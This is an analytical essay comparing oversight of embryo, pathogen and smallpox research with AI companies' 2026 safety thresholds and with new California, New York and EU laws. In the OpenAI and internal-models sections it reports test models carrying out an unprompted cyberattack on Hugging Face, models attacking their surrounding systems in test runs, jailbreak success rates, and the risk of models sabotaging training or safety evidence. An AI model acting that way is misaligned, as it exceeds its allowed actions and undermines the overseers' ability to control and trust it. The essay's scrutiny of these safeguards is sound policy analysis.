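Calls to extend the limit grew once scientists could reach it. The Council held a workshop on the question after the 2016 experiments. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*, participants found no particular reason to expect rapid progress from longer experiments, and the Council's former chair thought Parliament would want a much clearer scientific case. The Progress Educational Trust notes that the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines are voluntary, relaxed its own version of the rule.

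In November 2024 the HFEA's board decided to recommend extending the legal limit on human embryo research to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The HFEA published the board's papers and a recording of the meeting. It acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research, and that others think scientists should first learn more about the days before the present limit.

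The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) followed in December 2026 with a recommendation of 30 days, which would let researchers study how the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes. Any project going past day 14 would have to justify its own time limit, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence. The Council had consulted the public at length, including at a citizens' summit of 110 people.

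Smajdor objects that the public learned about the benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most from the change. She has a point, since two embryo researchers who welcomed the report, Norah Fogarty and Robin Lovell-Badge, had also reviewed a draft of the Council's 2025 briefing. But that briefing took no position on the limit, and it needed reviewers who understood embryos. Fogarty says the choice is an ethical one for society and that the report helped bring the public into it.

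The definition of trigger erosion fits a longer limit on embryo research badly, because the limit is meant to prevent a moral wrong, and no experiment can prove that an embryo matters less on day 20 than people thought in 1984. Scientists could now learn more by going past the limit than they could then. That is a legitimate reason to reopen the question, but it also means the pressure to extend the limit came just as it began to prevent research that scientists wanted to do.

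The UK limit on embryo research is still 14 days, two years after the regulator asked for 28, because only Parliament can change it. The proposed limit, who wants it and their reasons are all public. By contrast, Google DeepMind could reword its research-speed threshold on its own authority and describe the result as sharper.

### Restricted experiments

The Federal Select Agent Program requires prior approval for three kinds of experiment with the pathogens and toxins it controls:

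- making one of these agents resistant to a drug, if it isn't known to acquire the resistance naturally and the result could make the disease harder to control
- making DNA that carries the genes for an extremely lethal toxin, which at present means only botulinum toxin
- combining the 2003 SARS virus with the virus that causes COVID-19 in ways that transfer genes for virulence

A laboratory may not even keep the product of such an experiment without approval. This rule is stricter than the condition on EcoHealth's grant, which took effect only once a fast-growing virus existed.

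The program publishes its decisions every year. According to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, the latest report as of mid-2026 covered 2024 and came out in September 2025.

| Year | Requests that met the definition | Approved | Denied | Requests that did not need approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | 0 | None reported |

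All four requests that met the definition involved botulinum toxin. The program denied two in 2023 and approved the other two in 2024, and its reports give no reasons. A sentence of explanation in each report would show whether the two pairs were unrelated or the same scientists came back with safer plans, which would be a good example of review changing an experiment.

The program still relies on laboratories to recognize for themselves that an experiment is restricted. But at least five times in these years, someone asked about work that turned out not to need approval, which suggests that laboratories often ask when they are in doubt. Inspections give them a reason to ask. The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024 for 230 registered organizations, so its laboratories are inspected far more often than IRBs are. The program can suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration, refer the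 laboratory for fines and notify the FBI. It suspended two registrations in 2021 and revoked one, a company's, in 2023.

There has been at least one violation. Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses, violations at US labs*, based on records the conservative campaign group obtained, describes an organization that lost its registration, at least temporarily, after an inspection in January 2021. The reasons included breaches of the rules on restricted experiments and failures in security, training and record keeping. The breaches may have involved an unapproved experiment or something less serious.

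The program's annual report for 2021 probably covers the same case when it mentions a suspension for "multiple failures" to comply. But it doesn't connect any suspension with restricted experiments, and its section on those experiments states only that no request met the definition that year, so a reader would conclude that there had been no problem with them. Counts of requests leave out experiments that nobody submitted a request for, so the inspections matter more than the counts.

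The rules have both tightened and loosened over time. *Trimming tiers* reports that the list of controlled agents grew from 46 in 1996 to 79 by 2008, then fell to 66 after a 2010 presidential order to improve the program. Officials added the SARS combinations in 2021. Scientists can also ask the program to exclude a strain from the rules if they have data showing that it is weakened, and the program posts approved exclusions on its website. It approved one request and denied one in 2023, and denied the only new one in 2024. Under most export licence exceptions, by contrast, exporters decide for themselves whether they qualify.

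Prior approval has drawbacks for science. In 2008, *Antimicrobial Drug–Selection Markers for Burkholderia pseudomallei and B. mallei* criticized the lack of a public list of the resistance genes researchers were allowed to use in two dangerous bacteria. Geneticists routinely use such genes to pick out the cells they have altered. The article warned that continued delay could drive researchers out of the field.

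The definition is also narrow. None of the three categories covers making bird flu spread through the air, the experiment that started the dispute over gain-of-function research. The program shares this weakness with Regime B, whose strict reviewers saw only two of 20 dangerous projects. The rules seem to have worked for the experiments they name, but much of the danger comes from experiments they don't name.

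### Two laboratories with smallpox

Since smallpox was eradicated, WHO has authorized only two laboratories to keep the virus, one at the CDC in Atlanta and one at VECTOR, a Russian state research center near Novosibirsk. An advisory committee that WHO convened in 1999 oversees all research with the live virus, safety inspections of both sites, and the distribution of viral DNA to other scientists. The *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024) explains that WHO's member states, voting in the World Health Assembly, resolved in 2007 that the research must benefit public health.

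Much of what the committee oversees is fairly routine. The WHO program for 2020 to 2023 included reading the genomes of dozens of stored samples and improving diagnostic tests. Some of the committee's advice has been more contentious. Miller reports in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that the committee recommended letting the two laboratories insert a glowing marker gene into the virus to help test drugs, and letting other laboratories work with fragments of up to 20% of the virus's genome. Some researchers objected, and WHO had not yet approved the recommendations.

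It is unclear whether the committee has ever refused a proposal. At its 2014 meeting, the committee heard that every live-virus project approved for 2013 and 2014 was an extension of an earlier approval, according to WHO. This may be because the research takes a long time, or because nobody scrutinizes renewals closely.

The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, has repeatedly called for the remaining variola virus to be destroyed and complains that the World Health Assembly keeps deferring this. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* says the committee advised by consensus that the laboratories should keep the virus, that the Assembly endorsed this in 2024, and that the next review is due by 2029. The committee is in an awkward position because it both reviews the research and advises on whether there should be any, and if the Assembly ordered the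 virus destroyed, there would be no live-virus research left to review.

There are still arguments for keeping the virus. Countries used smallpox countermeasures against the recent outbreaks of mpox, a related disease. Destroying the stocks would also no longer put the virus out of reach, because scientists can build viruses from published sequences. In 2021 the committee noted that one country's scientists had reconstructed the COVID-19 virus before the country reported any cases (WHO describes this as a benefit of synthetic biology), and the Alberta team had already recreated horsepox. But this ability also weakens the case for keeping the stocks, since researchers who needed smallpox again could rebuild it.

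The critics are right that the end date keeps moving, but the requirement for review has stayed in place. The limit to two laboratories has had at least one lapse, the forgotten smallpox vials found at the FDA in 2014. Nobody was experimenting with them, but they had gone decades without the security smallpox requires. Synthesis is a greater threat to the arrangement, because inspecting two sites is enough only if nobody can make the virus elsewhere.

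### Comparing them with the weaker regimes

The table lists these three regimes above four that did worse. "Independent" means someone other than the researcher, exporter or funder decides whether the trigger applies.

| Regime | Objective trigger | Independent | Legal force | Published outcomes | Few actors | Low commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK embryo research | Yes | Yes | Criminal law | Licensed projects | Yes | Mostly |
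| Restricted experiments | Mostly | Partly | Regulation | Yearly totals | Yes | Partly |
| Smallpox research | Yes | Yes | Resolutions only | Meeting reports | Yes | Yes |
| IRBs | No | Partly | Regulation | No | No | No |
| DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | Partly | No | Funding condition | No | Partly | Mostly |
| P3CO review | No | No | Funding condition | In outline | Yes | Yes |
| Export licensing | Mostly | No | Criminal law | Yearly totals | No | No |

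Legal force does not separate the regimes that held from those that did not. Exporters can go to prison for breaking the rules, yet two-thirds of the trade that needs permission moves under exceptions. The smallpox committee works under resolutions that carry no criminal penalty, and it can manage without one partly because the two governments that hold the virus have their own reasons to keep it from everyone else. The law did matter in Britain, where it prevented the people it restrains from changing the limit themselves, but an ordinary regulation or a binding contract could do the same if somebody else controlled the wording.

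Publishing outcomes does not distinguish the regimes that held from those that did not either, since export officials also publish totals. Low commercial pressure does not distinguish them, because there was little money to be made from the work that P3CO review covered, and its trigger still let officials avoid sending a doubtful grant to the reviewers.

Triggers hold better when they are objective. All three of the stronger regimes have objective or nearly objective triggers, while IRBs and P3CO reviewers had to rely on words such as "minimal" and "reasonably". Objectivity also makes it less important who applies the trigger. A scientist can sincerely believe that a chimeric virus is unlikely to be dangerous, but there is little room for judgment about whether an embryo has passed day 14.

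However, a clear numerical limit works only if someone checks it promptly and it continues to reflect the danger. EcoHealth's grant set a tenfold limit on viral growth, but the report that should have revealed the result arrived almost two years late. The 40-bit limit on exported encryption became outdated as computers got faster.

Having few actors makes checking possible. Only the three stronger regimes combine few actors with a mostly objective trigger. P3CO review also had few actors but lacked a clear trigger, and export licensing has a detailed list but tens of thousands of applications. The recombinant DNA rules are a partial exception. Their core has lasted fifty years across a great many laboratories, though patchy minutes from local committees make it hard to tell how well it has held.

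Seven cases are too few to establish any of this. If each yes or no in the table came from a coin toss, there would still be up to a 12% chance that some feature or pair of features perfectly separated the top three rows from the other four. The real risk of finding a false pattern is higher, because anyone who grades these regimes already knows how they turned out.

The three may also have held because their problems were easier. Regulators can count days and vials, but nobody has found a comparable way to measure pandemic potential. A regulator who wants an objective trigger may have to settle for one that covers only part of the danger, as the rules on restricted experiments do.

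Finally, none of the three regimes has faced a large industry that badly wanted to do the research it restricts. For 26 years no scientist could reach the British limit, and there is no ordinary market for live smallpox. Botulinum toxin is the closest to an exception, because companies sell it as a drug. The program refused two requests involving the toxin in 2023, but it has not said who made them or how much money was at stake.

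## What happened when AI companies reached their own thresholds?

AI developers stand to lose large sums if they stop work, and the rules on embryos, restricted experiments and smallpox were never tested on an industry in that position. Developers also write their own thresholds, decide when a model has reached one, and can change the wording afterwards. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that it had reached a threshold near the top of its framework. OpenAI held back some of its work as a result, while Anthropic's policy no longer contained a promise to stop any work.

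### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. Its central promise, quoted by PC Gamer, was "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work fell behind. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, so the promise was vaguest for the models where the company would give up the most by pausing.

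Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times. These are the main changes up to May 2026, according to its public log.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The time allowed between rounds of testing rises from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Automating junior AI research and dramatically speeding up AI progress become separate thresholds |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The level 3 security standard covers fewer threats from insiders |
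| 3.0 | February 2026 | A complete rewrite drops the promise to pause and adds regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The threshold for speeding up AI research gets a clearer definition |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | A trust that helps to govern the company can ask for external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons changes |

Version 3.4 followed on 8 July and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic. The company has published marked-up comparisons for five of the eight revisions, which makes its changes much easier to trace than the change to Google DeepMind's "sharpened" threshold.

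With the 2024 revision, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Another set was not designed to give the early warning that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, and its list was more candid than the Federal Select Agent Program's annual reports. But Anthropic responded to a three-day delay by doubling the interval between rounds of tests. It reasoned that rushing makes tests worse, which is fair, but a shorter extension would also have prevented the rush.

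Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not tell whether its models had crossed the threshold for helping people make biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. In the same month, the company left the threshold unchanged but narrowed the security standard that went with the safeguards. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats the company had to guard against. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone a state had compromised.

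The safeguards also had a gap. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months with the bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, but a safeguard against misuse should not depend on that.

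### Why the company dropped it

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now recommendations, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps this wording. The promise to pause is gone, and since April the policy has stated only that Anthropic remains free to pause if it sees fit.

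Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite partly by the difficulty of knowing when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models also become available before such studies finish.

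Anthropic had hoped that a company reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, American policy shifted toward economic growth and competition. Some safeguards for later levels also looked impossible for one company to build. The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Competition was the main consideration. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause and careless ones do not, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. The company repeated this argument in June 2026, when it called for a coordinated pause and conceded that the main effect of one company stopping alone would be to let others take the lead (The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier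 AI*).

This resembles the case for relaxing export controls on encryption, except that the foreign ciphers already existed. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses while reckless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise before ever having to keep it, because of a forecast.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI's safeguards therefore apply by default, whereas Anthropic's current policy commits the company to its industry-wide recommendations only where Anthropic is confident that other relevant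 developers are following them too.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic replies that it always called the policy a living document, and that keeping levels 4 and 5 but defining them so loosely that compliance was easy would have been worse.

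That last point is a good one, because an open retreat damages trust less than a hollow promise. Mowshowitz is still right that it was a retreat. It was also a clear case of trigger erosion, since Anthropic never argued that the danger had fallen. The company expected more dangerous models and thought it could not meet its own conditions for building them.

In exchange, the company took on new reporting duties. It publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and publicly grades its progress on them. It also publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months, which outsiders must review in some circumstances.

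### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers AI that helps build better AI. The July policy gives two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling and the trend looks likely to speed up further.

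Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In the policy's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a ninefold gain. Because progress compounds, doubling that rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. To count as a doubling, progress must also beat the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research.

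Version 3.0 could be read as meaning either twice the progress or twice the output of each researcher, and in April Anthropic specified the first. The company considers this a clarification, but it chose the meaning that is harder to satisfy, because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make progress twice as fast. The July text, however, applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" the doubling, so the company need not wait for proof.

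Anthropic was close to the threshold for most of the year. In February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a factor of 1.97 would make it 76-fold and a factor of two would make it 81-fold, a difference that seems far too small to measure.

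METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible that they had crossed" the threshold by then. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

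The announcement came in a document for investors, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and later amended it twice. Zinner compared the three versions.

- In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
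- On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had missed an acceleration in the past.
- On 10 November it wrote that it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical report that accompanied its newest model, is dated 9 November. In it, the company wrote that the model had probably not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the company's determination, which is about where its research is heading rather than about a single model. But anyone who read only the system card would have missed the determination, which was the more important news. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

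A company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and penalties, so securities law may have done more than the safety policy to make the determination public. Investors may also have welcomed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as describing a business that depends on AI improving itself. A biologist who reports a dangerous experiment risks delay, whereas Anthropic was reporting something that could raise its share price. Its willingness to announce that it had reached this threshold is therefore weak evidence that it would announce reaching one that was bad for business.

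Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models on 29 November. The company's threshold for research speed no longer gives a doubling as the example, so outsiders have little to measure that statement against.

### What the determination required

In its policy, Anthropic says that if the research threshold is met, it will run ambitious security projects, keep and analyze logs of all its critical AI development, and test systematically whether its models behave as intended. Its own staff and tools must become better at breaking its safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty program. It must report on all of this, with a review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

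Nothing on the list requires the company to stop or delay a model. Some of the work was also finished or under way before the determination. The security projects had begun by April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal for breaking its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. A good threshold should encourage early preparation, but because of that preparation, the determination itself changed little on paper beyond the outside review.

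Anthropic slowed down three weeks later but did not say that the threshold was the reason. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next models from November to January, mainly to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. More than 100 staff were moving from capability work to safety and security, in addition to dozens who had moved earlier, as Constantin reports.

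The company also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. If a company trained a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would cover about 15% of the time between models, while 60 to 90 days would cover most or all of it. Amodei called the shorter period an experiment and said it might grow.

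Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused the delay, and he described these steps as voluntary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and a six-week delay is not an open-ended pause. But he also called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause partly because acting alone would achieve too little, yet nine months later it accepted a competitive disadvantage alone. This counts in favor of the company's intentions but less in favor of its policy, because nobody outside the company could have known that the delay was coming or insisted on it.

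### Who checked Anthropic's work

Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports began as an experiment. METR reviewed a pilot report on the model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, before the policy required one (Anthropic (2025)).

METR's next review was more critical. Anthropic's first full report, in February 2026, rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines anticipated in METR's updated review. METR's public disagreement therefore seemed to be changing the report, but the models the report described had been in use for months.

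The autumn review went much further. METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI (Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It looked for a threshold crossing that Anthropic had not declared, which resembles the audit of unflagged cases that nobody has done for P3CO review.

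Much of the evidence for the November determination is not public. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's published review, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether important findings depended on it. Those are better terms than GAO got when it asked about the P3CO group. But the redactions covered forecasts for future models, and the determination was about expected progress. According to Zinner, Anthropic's filing also does not name the future models the company has in mind or give the size of the acceleration it expects.

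The other limit on outside review is time. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date the August report covered, and Anthropic's next system card was ready four days later. A reviewer on that schedule can still correct the record, but too late to delay a model's release.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that can ask for reviews under version 3.2, is meant to be independent. Its trustees have no financial stake and can appoint most of the directors. But Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report. He also reads the share filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

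### OpenAI and the Astra model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, has two main levels of danger. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat and also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

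Two events in the summer of 2026 led OpenAI to slow down. In July, models that the company was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone telling them to (Fortune (2026)). On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests of Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

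| What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet, until it had safer arrangements | The attack |
| Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | The attack |
| Stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules | The threshold |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools | The threshold |
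| Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August | Both |
| Limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at release | The threshold |

An accident, not the threshold, prompted the two-week pause, which is the best-known of these measures and the clearest stop. An accident also prompted the gain-of-function pause in 2014. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training runs in which models used tools.

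The threshold still had effects. A significant number of Astra workloads remained on hold on 18 August, and the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. The White House learned of the delay only because OpenAI chose to tell it.

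On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model the company had given that label. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the system.

In the same statement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also used classifiers and monitoring, and initially restricted advanced security work to a small group of testers.

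In another test, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the July attack to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. Astra's predecessor tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, though OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about.

Restricting access also hinders some defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI accepted that the limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security flaws. An attacker who already has a comparable tool benefits for as long as defenders lack one.

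OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out Critical capability to declaring the model safe enough to release. It restarted the large run for future versions of Astra four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. This may have complied with the framework, because the company had applied Critical-level security since 7 August and restarted the run after its new requirements were in place. But OpenAI wrote those requirements and decided when it had met them. It had promised to work with government agencies and safety organizations on testing Astra's capabilities, and it did not say in its 1 September statement what any of them concluded.

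The company also said on 18 August that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, and that it would revise the framework to better cover training and future models. Two weeks later, it still used the existing framework to approve Astra. The company described a move toward more safeguards, so this is not erosion so far. Whether it becomes erosion will depend on any changes to the definition of Critical and the clause about rivals.

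### Models that nobody outside can use

Astra was dangerous before anyone outside OpenAI could use it, and so were the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented that attack, but the models were running in a research environment without those safeguards. A rule requiring review only at release would not have applied to any of these models at that stage.

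Anthropic's August report disclosed a similar gap between its internal and released models. An internal system called Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the company's best released model at the time (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so a release-based trigger would never have required a review of it, however much work it did inside the company.

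That work matters because a model can help build its successor. Anthropic warns in its policy that, in the near term, models are most likely to have the opportunity for serious sabotage inside AI companies. A model there could interfere with how the next one is trained, or with the evidence people use to judge its safety. The policy addresses this mainly through risk reports, which cover some unreleased models. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before a model goes into internal use. The company's own staff run both the models and that review.

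The 14-day wait is the first Anthropic measure to put a fixed delay on this kind of use. Like the limit on embryo research, it is easy to count, but to verify it outsiders would still need the date training ended and a log of what the model did afterwards. Evaluators working inside the company, whom Anthropic agreed to admit this autumn, could check both.

### Did the thresholds hold?

These are the four tests of whether a trigger held, applied to the three thresholds that mattered most.

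| | Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic's research threshold | OpenAI's Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fired on the right cases | Never needed | Yes, possibly months late | Yes |
| The work waited | Never needed | Policy required no wait | Partly |
| Review could change the outcome | Never needed | It changed reports, not development | Yes, but OpenAI reviewed itself |
| It moved only when the evidence did | No | Mixed | Not yet clear |

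In the companies' defense, they treated doubt as a reason for safeguards, Anthropic when it could not rule out that its model could help with biological weapons and OpenAI when it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. Under P3CO, a lack of data had counted against review. The companies' rule is better for a technology that nobody fully understands, and both followed it at some expense. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within a day of forming them, more than three weeks before it was sure.

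A critic can reply that the companies were strict about adding safeguards but lenient about stopping. Anthropic removed its one firm commitment to stop before it could apply. When its research threshold was met, the policy called for reports and more safety work. OpenAI did hold back work, but it set the conditions for resuming and then assessed its own results. At both companies, the people who applied the trigger could also rewrite it, which none of the stronger regimes in biology allowed.

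The critic has the better case on whether companies stop, but the defender has the better case on whether they notice and disclose dangers. A company can disclose a danger and still keep its lead, so disclosure is weak evidence of what it would do if safety required it to fall behind for a year. The largest sacrifices on record here are three weeks of restricted work on Astra and six weeks before Anthropic's next training run, and both companies chose the length themselves.

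Anthropic's decision in January should be informative. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Unless it publishes beforehand what would satisfy it, outsiders will have no standard to compare the decision with and will have to take its word for any explanation it gives after training starts.

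## Do governments now require review before an AI model is released?

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires AI developers to get permission before releasing a model. But California, New York and the EU have passed laws on frontier models, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release.

A law can require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report risks and accidents to officials, or to wait until someone else has decided whether it may proceed. Only the last of these requires review before proceeding. The California, New York and EU laws rely on publishing and reporting.

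### Holding developers to their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for identifying and handling catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency services office about serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The office also receives regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, so the law covers systems like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.

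New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how to meet these duties. Developers that sign it define their own risk levels, and send the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model by the time of release. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in other ways that it complies.

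| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who sets the danger thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer, under the code |
| If the developer rewrites them | It publishes the change and its reasons | It publishes the change and its reasons | It sends the new version to the AI Office |
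| Wait for approval before release | No | No | No |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with $50 billion in revenue would risk a penalty of up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California. The European Commission can also tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but only once the model is on the market.

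Developers can't rewrite the computing thresholds, which are nearly as objective as the 14-day limit on embryo research. But the thresholds measure the computing used in training, not how dangerous the model is, so they could go out of date as the 40-bit limit on encryption did. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using about 1.1 × 10^25, far below California's threshold and barely above Europe's. The newest models would still be covered, because developers also keep using more computing power. But the thresholds could miss models that match the frontier models of two years earlier with less computing power.

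Someone outside the companies would have to notice this and update the number. Lawmakers considered letting California's attorney general write detailed rules, but the final version of SB 53 only has the state's Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*.

The developer controls the thresholds inside its framework. A company could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and still comply with SB 53 by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. This still improves on the silent revisions that Zhu found, because hiding a material change would now be illegal. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to promise vaguely, because they can be fined for breaking a precise promise and a vague one is hard to break.

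### Who checks in California?

SB 53 is a reduced version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The earlier bill would have required safety procedures before training, yearly third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The auditors would have been best placed to find out whether a developer had applied its own thresholds honestly.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that without them, the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The two breaches of the recombinant DNA rules came to light in roughly this way. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, which should make such reports more likely.

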